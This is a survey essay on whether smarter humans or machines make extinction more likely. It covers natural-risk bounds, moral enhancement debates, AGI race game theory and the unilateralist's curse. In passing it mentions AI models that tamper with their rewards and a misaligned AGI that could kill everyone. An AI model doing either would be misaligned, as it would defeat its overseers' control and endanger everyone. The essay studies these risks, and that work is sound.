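*If Only We Were Smarter!* (Torres 2010), first published under the name Philippe Verdoux, argues similarly against the hope that smarter people would solve humanity's problems. As human ancestors' brains grew, their stone tools improved. Large animals later vanished from the places where people arrived, partly because of hunting, and by Torres's figures species now die out at roughly 100 times the normal rate. Torres infers that destructiveness has grown along with intelligence. But population and accumulated knowledge grew too. Human brains changed little between the first farms and the first atomic bomb, so most of the new danger in that period came from what people had learned and passed on.

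To find out whether intelligence has made extinction more likely overall, one would have to compare the risks it creates with the natural risks it could remove. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate the natural part from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction is *μ* every year, the chance of surviving for *T* years is:

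*P* = (1 − *μ*)<sup>*T*</sup>

If the annual risk of human extinction, *μ*, were 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about 10%, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a rate below 1 in 870,000. Only survivors can do this calculation, which might make the past look safer than it was, but Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think this bias is unlikely to affect their bounds.

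The method gives no similar guarantee about dangers that earlier humans never faced. The first nuclear explosion was about 81 years ago. Even if nuclear weapons had carried a 2.8% chance of human extinction every year since then, humanity would still have had a 10% chance of surviving until now. Estimates of the risks humans create therefore have to come from other evidence, such as studies of how wars start or how engineered diseases might spread. To be comparable, estimates also have to cover the same outcome over the same length of time. Sagan's figure for asteroids, for example, is for the end of civilization, which some people might survive.

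Torres reports expert estimates of a 25% to 50% chance that humanity will annihilate itself within a century. These judgements have no long record to support them, but self-made risk could be much lower and still exceed natural risk. A natural rate of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 0.11% a century. If natural risk is no higher than that, even perfect protection from asteroids and volcanoes would reduce the total risk by at most 0.11 percentage points. A self-made risk of 1% a century would be about nine times as large. Klotz's pessimism is therefore easy to defend for the present century.

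Sagan's argument is stronger over a much longer period. Suppose the natural risk is one in a million a year, and an intelligent species runs a single 20% risk of destroying itself before it becomes safe from every danger. A species that could not protect itself would face the same 20% risk over about 220,000 years, and after that the intelligent species would be more likely to have survived. This assumes that the dangerous period ends. Klotz doubts that it will, because he thinks intelligence creates dangers faster than defences. But humans had general intelligence and no nuclear weapons for more than 99.9% of their history, so intelligence does not always bring such dangers.

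Klotz expects even a well-aligned AGI, one whose goals match human values, to have the same problem, because it could still change the world in ways that it failed to predict. He rejects the reply that engineers could keep the benefits and leave out the dangers, because nobody has explained how to separate them. However, his argument holds only if the power to act keeps exceeding foresight, and a machine that was better at inventing things might also be better at predicting their effects. An aligned AGI could check its own inventions for dangers, but nobody can learn from fossils whether it would find them in time.

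## Would a smarter humanity be safer?

Fossils also can't show what would happen if people deliberately made themselves more intelligent. Drugs that treat Alzheimer's disease and attention deficit disorder may also improve memory and learning in healthy people, and genetic methods could one day do far more. Philosophers and writers on AI risk disagree about whether such cognitive enhancement would make a catastrophe less likely. Few doubt that smarter people would invent more, so they argue mostly about whether the inventions would make everyone safer.

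### The case for better people before cleverer ones

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defend an argument against cognitive enhancement by itself that the two philosophers first published in 2008. It has five steps:

- Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
- As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions of people, for example with biological weapons. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
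- In a population of billions, a few people are bound to want to use such weapons, unless moral enhancement changes people very widely.
- Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
- So scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", and cognitive enhancement adds to the harm until effective moral enhancement arrives.

By moral enhancement they mean above all strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They doubt that education will be enough, because people have improved much less morally since Socrates than their tools have technically. They think biology influences both traits, partly because identical twins tend to resemble each other in them, so they want researchers to look for drugs or genetic changes as well. They would make such methods compulsory if these ever became safe and effective.

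Their conclusion is modest, because a development can be worse in one respect and still better overall. But critics had some reason to read it as a call to slow science, since the two also wrote in 2008 that "it will be bad for us that scientific knowledge continues to grow". They have since speculated that technological progress became bad on the whole around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first gave people the power to end worthwhile life on Earth. They think it will stay bad as long as people can't handle that power responsibly.

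### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Persson and Savulescu claimed that it is almost never possible to save as many lives as a person can take in the same time. Their original example was the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls this claim "manifestly absurd". In December 2009, for example, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Giving polio vaccine to 32 children takes only minutes. A measure that ends a disease for good, as vaccination ended smallpox, goes on saving lives every year.

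Persson and Savulescu reply that hardly anyone will ever be in Schuringa's position, while most people with a car could drive into a crowd on any day. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, including badly run ones. Someone who released the virus in the world's main airports could start an epidemic much faster and with much less medical knowledge. Persson and Savulescu think killing is easier than saving lives because a person stays alive only while many conditions hold, and a killer needs to remove just one.

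Whether humanity survives depends on what everybody does, not only on how much harm one person could do. Most drivers could kill several people on the way to work, but almost none do. Defenders can also outnumber attackers and prepare in advance.

The first step is more convincing when the harm is extinction. Harris points out that a good person could save the world as quickly as a bad person could destroy it with a doomsday machine, by killing the bad person just before he sets it off. Persson and Savulescu reply that the rescue lasts only until the next threat, while a destroyer has to succeed only once.

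### People who are both able and willing

The second and third steps are about numbers. Suppose that *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each of them has a probability *w* of being willing to. The chance that one particular person is unwilling is 1 − *w*, and the chance that all of them are is (1 − *w*)<sup>*N*</sup>. So the chance that at least one person is both able and willing is:

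*P* = 1 − (1 − *w*)<sup>*N*</sup>

| People able (*N*) | Chance that each is willing (*w*) | Chance that at least one is both |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 63% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 39% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |

An example with invented numbers illustrates what Persson and Savulescu fear. If enhancement makes ten times as many people able to cause a catastrophe, but makes people half as willing to cause one, the chance of a catastrophe rises from about 10% to about 39%. Willingness would have to fall to a tenth of its old level to keep the risk the same.

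The formula assumes that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's, but people recruit each other and share grievances. Suppose the 1,000 able people belonged to ten groups of 100, and the members of each group were always either all willing or all unwilling. The chance that at least one person was willing would be only about 0.1%, but that person would have 99 helpers. The formula also gives everyone the same *w*. Long training and a good career may make able people less willing than average, but somebody who already wants to kill may seek out the training for that purpose.

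People who are able and willing to try may also fail. If defenders stopped four out of five attempts, the 39% in the table would fall back to about 10%. Harris thinks cognitive enhancement would help here, because cleverer scientists might produce a vaccine in time. Persson and Savulescu were less hopeful, and mentioned an Ebola vaccine that worked in monkeys only when given within 30 minutes of exposure. Their example is weaker now, since European and American regulators approved an effective vaccine against the deadliest species of the virus in 2019. But that vaccine took many years to develop, and scientists might not have that long to respond to a new engineered disease.

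Harris also objects that wickedness is only part of the problem. He quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that "in a global village there will be global village idiots". Moral enhancement would do little about a well-meaning person who miscalculates. Persson and Savulescu accept this and say they claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary, not sufficient.

The formula can include both kinds of danger. If *w* is 1 in 10,000, half from malice and half from incompetence, moral enhancement that removed all malice would reduce *w* to 1 in 20,000. With 1,000 able people, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from about 10% to about 5%. Cognitive enhancement might reduce incompetence, but it would probably also increase the number of able people.

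### The wait for moral enhancement

Even if moral enhancement would help, it still has to be invented. Fenton (2010) points out in *The perils of failing to enhance* that science must advance a good deal before a drug can make people more just, and that cognitive enhancement would speed up this science. Slowing cognitive enhancement would therefore slow the development of moral enhancement too. Harris had worried that people would die during the delay from diseases that faster research could have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend this worry and argue that such a delay also threatens the development of moral enhancement.

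Persson and Savulescu reply that they never called for a pause in cognitive enhancement. They want moral enhancement as well, and want some of the faster research to go into it. This removes the contradiction, but also much of the warning's practical force. If cognitive enhancement goes ahead, the new weapons may come before the moral enhancement that is supposed to make them safe. Persson and Savulescu concede that biological methods will take time to develop, "quite possibly too much time".

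Fenton also objects to how they compare risks with benefits. They had likened scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, which they thought it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton replies that the gains are small only for people who already live well, not for those who face disease or failed harvests.

Large gains for people alive today may not justify a risk to everyone who could ever live. Fenton makes a better argument for enhancement, which is that refusing it is also a gamble. If humanity already faces a 5% risk that smarter scientists could cut to 2%, and enhancement adds a new risk of 1%, then enhancement lowers the total from 5% to about 3%. Fenton's example is climate change, but a natural pandemic or an asteroid may be a better one, since warming could be terrible without killing everyone.

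Another reply is that cognitive and moral enhancement overlap, so neither can be put before the other. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, by the philosophers Adam Carter and Emma Gordon, argues that anyone who aims to improve a person's thinking must partly aim at moral goods, because thinking well requires them. According to the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Carter and Gordon would judge possible enhancements without relying on the distinction.

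It is plausible that a smarter humanity would be safer if thinking well includes honesty with oneself and a willingness to listen. It is much less plausible that a pill that improves memory would make humanity safer. A chemist planning a poisoning could take the pill and remember more chemistry without becoming any kinder.

Harris makes a similar claim about the effects of knowledge. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs, and he credits education and law with reducing it. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but note that Harris himself calls people "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. More knowledge will not help someone who already knows what is right but doesn't do it.

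Harris has one objection to moral enhancement that doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Borrowing a line from Milton, he says people should be "free to fall", and he would not want to give up that freedom to survive. Persson and Savulescu reply that very good people are no less free than others just because they can't bring themselves to do something cruel. If they are right, moral enhancement could leave people free, though a law forcing everyone to take it would still restrict their freedom.

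### Does faster progress shorten the danger?

Persson and Savulescu stress that cognitive enhancement would bring new weapons sooner. It might also bring defences sooner. In chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a device that speeds up everything equally. The device would make no difference, because the same events would happen in the same order. So enhancement matters only if it speeds up some things more than others. Bostrom supposes that it would mainly speed up technology and other large-scale changes, while everyday life went on at its usual pace.

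Whether a smarter humanity would be safer depends on the kind of risk. Bostrom uses the term "state risks" for those that build up for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition. Asteroids are one example, and nuclear war is another for as long as armed states have no authority above them. "Step risks" are ones that people face once, at a transition. Creating the first superintelligent machine could be one, and going through that transition twice as fast wouldn't halve the danger.

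Faster progress reduces state risks, because people reach safety sooner. It does not by itself reduce step risks, and it may increase them by leaving less time to prepare. Suppose humanity faces a state risk of 0.1% a year for a century and then a transition with a 10% risk. The total risk is about 19%. If progress were twice as fast, the wait would last 50 years and the total would fall to about 14%. But if the faster pace also raised the transition risk to 20%, the total would be about 24%.

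Bostrom thinks that the current level of state risk is low enough that a ten-year delay would add little danger. Speed therefore matters mainly because it affects how well prepared people are when they reach the dangerous step. Enhancement would give them fewer years to prepare, but they would use those years better.

Whether humanity should give up time in exchange for greater intelligence depends on what it has to learn. Bostrom imagines a new weapon that gives every major war a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity. In that case, extra years might help more than extra intelligence, because countries could use them to lose the habit of fighting, as the members of the European Union have done. Controlling a superintelligent machine seems to depend more on theory and foresight, which intelligence improves directly.

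Bostrom's distinction also reveals a gap in Persson and Savulescu's argument. A weapon that small groups can build creates a state risk, which lasts until someone finds a defence. Suppose that such a weapon will appear in 20 years and a full defence in 40, with a 1% risk of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is about 18%. If enhancement doubled the speed of both inventions, people would face the danger for only ten years and the total would be about 10%, even though the weapon came sooner. But if the defence were something like a treaty, which cleverer scientists might not speed up at all, the danger would last from year 10 to year 40 and the total would be about 26%.

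### Clever people who mean well

*Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation* (Roko, 2009) started a debate on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. During the debate, Roko argued that smarter people would believe fewer falsehoods and vote for better governments. One of the main objections was that the people who create the greatest dangers may be neither wicked nor stupid.

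Anders Sandberg, a researcher on human enhancement, thought that enhancement might benefit society more than the person enhanced. If everyone became 1% smarter, daily life would hardly change, but the economy might grow by a few percent and governments might make better decisions. If an enhancement drug had side effects, each person might prefer that everybody else take it, which could create a free-rider problem.

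For evidence, Sandberg cited a 2008 study of nations by the psychologist Heiner Rindermann, who found that education and cognitive ability had larger effects on democracy and the rule of law than wealth did. Others in the debate doubted that such correlations prove much. Well-governed countries tend to have better schools and healthier children, which would raise test scores even if intelligence didn't improve government. Sandberg said he didn't know whether enhancement would reduce existential risk, though he thought it probably would.

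One commenter argued the opposite, that the most pressing dangers, such as accidents with biotechnology or AI, come from "moderately intelligent, well-intentioned, and rational humans", so having more of these people would increase the risk. They could cause a disaster just by working on a problem that is much easier to get wrong than to get right. The Australian researchers who accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus fit this description.

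Other commenters answered that smarter people would also be better at preventing accidents, and that knowing both effects exist isn't enough to determine which is larger. Which effect is larger may depend on how much intelligence each task takes. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose creating some danger takes an IQ of 130 and seeing how to prevent it takes 145. About 2.3% of people reach 130 and about 0.13% reach 145, so there are roughly 17 potential creators for every potential preventer. If everyone gained 15 points, about 16% would reach 130 and 2.3% would reach 145, and the ratio would fall to about 7 to 1.

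So a general rise in intelligence favours whichever task is harder. But the number of people able to create the danger would also grow sevenfold. If a single one of them could cause a catastrophe, a better ratio of people able to prevent the danger to people able to create it might do little to make humanity safer. If preventing the danger took less intelligence than creating it, that ratio would get worse too.

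The debaters also disagreed about the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. The exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo. He didn't fire, and by some accounts a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. One commenter saw this as a smart man stopping a stupid one. Another thought that wanting to consider the consequences mattered more than IQ.

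Nothing in the story shows that Arkhipov had the higher IQ. He may have been calmer, or less tired. The crisis does suggest that good judgement reduces the risk from existing weapons, but building those weapons took many very intelligent people.

### The reversal test

Someone in the 2009 debate asked whether people who think higher IQ increases existential risk also think lead in the water supply would reduce it. This is a form of the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006. If an increase in something seems bad, one asks whether a decrease would be good. Anyone who thinks both would be bad needs a reason to believe that the present level is the best.

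tsvibt, whose full name is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, uses this test in his case for HIA. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and finds it implausible that today's level is the safest possible. More intelligence would therefore probably make people safer. He adds that this is not really a proof.

One person in the 2009 debate accepted that lower intelligence would be safer, saying that existential risk would fall drastically if nobody had an IQ above 100, but soon had doubts. The best reply, from a commenter, was that such a population might face less danger each year but would never escape it, so its total risk over all time would approach 100%. In Bostrom's terms, it would face a state risk forever. The reversal test can therefore give different answers for the next fifty years and the next million years.

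*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives one reason why today's level of human intelligence could be safer than a higher or lower one. Laws, customs and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in intelligence could disrupt the systems that now restrain dangerous research. This is a better argument against rapid enhancement than against slow enhancement, which would give institutions time to adjust.

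Another reason is that people can't undo their inventions by becoming less intelligent. A less intelligent population would still have nuclear weapons and would handle them worse, while a more intelligent one would handle them better but might invent something more dangerous. Both changes could therefore increase the risk without any strange coincidence. Enhancement could still be safe, but the reversal test can't settle the matter without evidence about what the extra intelligence would produce.

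### Where the extra talent would go

tsvibt agrees with Persson and Savulescu that harm is easier than help, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, while a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. It is likewise easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to get useful power from it. Good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones, so a shortage of ideas mainly holds back the good ones.

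He thinks this matters most when people get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if the first misaligned AGI kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it. Trial and error can eventually produce an AGI of some kind, but building a safe one on the first attempt requires theory, which takes intelligence to develop.

The disagreement with Persson and Savulescu depends on whether people can already do the damage. If they can, as with nuclear weapons, extra intelligence adds little to the danger and may help them escape it. If the damage still requires difficult discoveries, as with AGI for as long as nobody knows how to build it, extra intelligence brings it closer.

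*HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which tsvibt tries to argue against his own position, therefore compares two kinds of AI work. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful, and alignment research tries to give them goals that match human values. The essay gives several reasons why extra talent would do more for capabilities:

- Capabilities researchers can test their ideas on existing systems and see at once what works. Many problems in alignment may not appear until someone builds an actual AGI.
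- A new training method can be combined with many existing designs and datasets, so one advance leads to others. Progress in alignment often consists of learning why an approach can't work.
- Many groups can work on capabilities side by side. In alignment, a researcher has to understand most of the known obstacles before starting on anything useful.
- Alignment depends more on patience, humility and judgement, which an increase in IQ might not bring.

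Financial incentives also favour work on AI capabilities. A gifted child may grow up hearing warnings about AI and then find that the best-paid jobs are at AI companies.

The first of these reasons now looks overstated. Researchers can already study models that tamper with their rewards or learn the wrong goal, as in the video game experiment with the coin, so they have somewhat more to work with than the essay suggests. But they may learn little from experiments on today's models about a system that can outwit its testers, and the other reasons still hold.

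Enhancement would also have to speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, as tsvibt himself points out. Suppose that at today's pace researchers would need 30 years to build AGI and 60 years to learn how to align it. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would need 15 and 30 years, and unaligned AGI would still come first. Voters and legislators, most of whom would not be any smarter, would have 15 fewer years to respond. For alignment to come first, enhancement would have to speed it up by more than twice the factor by which it sped up capabilities.

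The kind of capabilities research also matters. tsvibt separates large training runs, which apply more money and computing power to proven ideas, from theoretical work that people can do on ordinary computers. HIA would probably speed up theory more, because theory depends more on brilliant ideas. Theory is also much harder to regulate, since a government can find a large data centre by its electricity use but can't easily find individual theorists.

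tsvibt has two further reasons for hope, neither of which requires anyone to solve alignment. If millions of new geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing ageing, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI for the same benefits. And AI researchers now find it easy to dismiss critics who know less about AI than they do. They would find it harder if a large number of obviously smarter and better-informed people told them to stop.

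One commenter under the second essay doubted that intelligence makes people respond sensibly to such dangers. By the commenter's first estimate, about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. (A later estimate, which allowed for differences between countries, was about 7.5 million.) But few people of any kind do this work, so the very intelligent should be compared with everyone else. If one in 10,000 of them did it, and one in a million of the rest, the very intelligent would be 100 times as likely to do it, even though only about 1,100 of the 11 million would. Nobody in the discussion had figures for this comparison, which would also need to count how many of the 11 million work on making AI more powerful.

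### Would enhancement come in time?

For dangers without a deadline, such as asteroids, the effect of enhancement on safety depends on whether it speeds up protection at least as much as it speeds up new threats. AGI may have a deadline, and enhancement might come too late to help. The methods that tsvibt considers most likely to work involve choosing or changing the genes of embryos, and the resulting children would need a long time to grow up and become scientists.

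According to one estimate in the discussion of the second essay, investing $200 million to $1 billion could produce a powerful method within 5 to 10 years. If the first enhanced children became researchers at 25, they would start work 30 to 35 years from now, and there would be few of them at first. A more sceptical commenter guessed that large gains would take about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood safely before anyone tried bigger changes. The same commenter expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that. On those forecasts, superintelligence would arrive within 30 years, which is the earliest that enhanced children could begin research.

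tsvibt thinks there is a substantial chance that AGI will take longer. Some methods could also work faster, for example brain implants for adults, but these remain speculative. He argues that bringing enhancement forward is useful even if nobody knows the deadline, since each year gained would help if AGI arrived just after the enhanced researchers did.

The objection that enhanced people would go to work for AI companies is weaker if enhancement comes too late to help with AGI, because they would then also be too late to make it more dangerous. But an enhancement programme could cause some harm much sooner. The second essay suggests that AI developers might hurry to finish before enhanced people replaced or stopped them, and that governments might push for AGI if a rival had an enhancement programme. Both could react as soon as such a programme looked serious, decades before any enhanced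 people became scientists.

For AGI, timing probably matters more than the philosophical premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, sees human intelligence amplification as a main way to survive AGI, and hopes that much smarter people would solve alignment. But tsvibt notes that this plan assumes people have already delayed AGI, which they would have to do with the intelligence they have now.

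## Does competition make capable agents more dangerous?

Delaying AGI is difficult partly because a developer that waits may lose to one that doesn't. Two clever rivals can still race even if both understand the danger and want to survive. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when this happens.

### Two developers who can race or hold

Suppose two developers are close to building AGI. Each can race (build it as fast as possible) or hold (go no faster than safety research allows). If both hold, each gets a payoff of 0.5. If at least one races and the world survives, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If there is a catastrophe, both get −1. Let *p* be the probability that racing ends in catastrophe, and assume for now that it is the same whether one developer races or both do.

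A developer that races against a rival who holds will win if the world survives, so on average it gets:

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−1) = 1 − 2*p*

Holding would have given it 0.5, so racing is tempting only if *p* is below 0.25. If the rival races, a developer that holds can't win, and it gets −*p* on average. If it races too, it has an even chance of winning:

(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × (−1) = 0.5 − 1.5*p*

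This is better than −*p* for every *p* below 1.

| *p* | Both hold | Race while the rival holds | Hold while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

At 10%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, and each ends up with 0.35 instead of the 0.5 it would have had if both had cooperated. At 30%, it is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to race if the other races.

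Knowing that the risk is high can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but it does not end the race. At a 60% risk of catastrophe, two developers who are already racing would both be much better off if they both stopped. But one that stopped alone would go from −0.4 to −0.6, because it would give up its chance of winning and face the same chance of catastrophe. Stopping alone would be worse than racing however bad the catastrophe was. If catastrophe counted as −10, a developer would gain by racing against a rival who had stopped only if *p* were below about 4.5%, but it would still do better to race if its rival was racing.

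In the assurance game, each developer's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If it thinks that the rival will hold with probability *h*, holding is better when:

*h* > (1 − *p*) / 3*p*

If the risk is 30%, a developer has to be at least 78% sure that its rival will hold back before holding back is its own best choice. If the risk is 50%, it has to be only 33% sure. Better foresight therefore helps most when both developers have it and know that they do. If the true risk is 40% but the rival believes it is 10%, the rival will race, and the developer who knows the true risk does best by racing too.

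National leaders may find defeat almost as frightening as extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) suggests that a government could rationally accept a 10% chance of human extinction if the alternative was a 99% chance of losing a war. For example, to a leader who thinks defeat is half as bad as extinction, a 99% chance of defeat is as bad as a 49.5% chance of extinction.

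### When a second racer adds to the danger

Two developers racing to build AI are probably more dangerous than one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) compares the most capable AI a developer has built with the most capable AI it could handle safely. Researchers use today's AI systems to work out how to make the next ones safe. If developers race and replace each system twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use it for safety work, so they know less about safety when the next system arrives.

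If each racer separately brings a risk of *p*, the chance of catastrophe when both race is 1 − (1 − *p*)². When *p* is 40%, that chance is 64%, and each racer gets 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.64 = −0.46. A developer that dropped out while its rival kept racing would do better, getting −0.40. Under this assumption, racing is the best reply to a racer only if *p* is below one third. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 25% and an assurance game between 25% and 33%. Above 33%, each developer prefers to hold whatever the other does, so developers who knew the risk was that high would not race.

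A second developer in the race could also make the world safer if it were more careful than the first. Suppose a careless developer's AI had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful developer's had a 10% chance, and only the winner's AI mattered. An even race between them would carry a 25% risk, compared with 40% if the careless developer were alone. But this works only if the careful developer stays careful while racing, and careless developers may think they are the careful ones.

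Two economists found similar ranges in a more realistic game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at a lower rate *β* as its rival's improves. If the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant *λ* whenever AI is ahead of safety research, there are three cases:

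- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and an agreement to keep pace with safety research would not last.
- If *λ* is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may race or keep pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, keeping pace can last and endless racing can't.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. There are two cutoffs because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. When both firms slow down, each gives up the profits from its own progress but avoids the losses from its rival's. A firm that slows down alone gives up those profits without avoiding the losses. In one of the paper's examples from the middle range, a leader that slowed down while its rival raced would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it raced,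 a tiny difference but enough to keep the race going.

Faster safety research and greater patience both make restraint easier. The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### Racing to the precipice

Developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

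A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a team may know its budget and staff but have no idea how hard the problem is. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which it had a 1/*n* chance of doing anyway. The gain equals the loss when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*,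 which gives:

*s* = *μ* / *en*

If *μ* is at least as large as enmity multiplied by the number of teams, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same enmity and *μ*, the chance is 80%.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. These are the results for two teams, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

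| *μ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More information can raise the danger because it tells teams when carelessness will pay. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. (In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind likewise chose unsafe development more often.)

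When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from overtaking is at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster to stay in front. If the teams are tied, they take no precautions at all.

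The danger is lower when skill matters more to the outcome (a larger *μ*), because teams then usually differ so much in capability that cutting back on safety would rarely change who wins. Lower enmity between teams also always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does.

More intelligent teams would not necessarily be safer. If every team's capability rose by the same amount, every score would rise equally and the danger would not change. Greater intelligence would reduce the danger if it widened the gaps between teams, or if it let them invent precautions that slow them down less, a possibility the model leaves out. If it helped weaker teams catch up, the race would be closer and the danger could rise.

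### When everyone means well

Agents who aren't rivals can have a similar problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom could take a drastic step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If each decides independently, the most optimistic one acts, even if all the others think it is a mistake. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

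Suppose the true value of the step is −1, so nobody should take it. Each agent estimates that value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. No agent wants to do harm, but the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five, by the same formula as for people who are able and willing to cause a catastrophe.

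Better judgement shrinks the effect if it makes errors smaller. If the standard deviation of those errors fell from 1 to 0.5, each agent would be wrong 2.3% of the time, and the chance that one of the four acted would fall to about 9%. But this gain could disappear if greater intelligence also made more people able to take the step. With 30 such agents the chance would be back at 50%, and with 40 it would be 60%.

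Agents can also judge better by allowing for the curse. An agent about to act alone should ask why nobody else has acted, since the most likely explanation may be that the others judged more accurately. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious agents should be when harmful and beneficial steps are equally common and each agent's errors in estimating a step's value vary as much as the true values do. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

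They also recommend voting. If five agents, each with the original 16% chance of error, followed the majority, they would take the harmful step only about 3% of the time. Voting works less well if the errors are not independent. People who have read the same books and trust the same experts may all make the same mistake, and then voting or higher average intelligence may not help much.

A disastrous project is more likely to go ahead when many groups can each decide to pursue it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each of the 72 had an independent 2% chance of wrongly deciding that a disastrous project was safe, the chance that at least one did so would be about 77%.

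A forum post called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice to conform might have made history worse, though they suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. Their advice would have counted against Daniel Ellsberg's leaking secret documents about the Vietnam War, since most people with access to the documents apparently opposed a leak. A better reply for existential risks is that people can recover from most bad decisions but not from extinction, so a rule that would have been too cautious for most of history could still be right for these risks.

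### Competition can choose the goals

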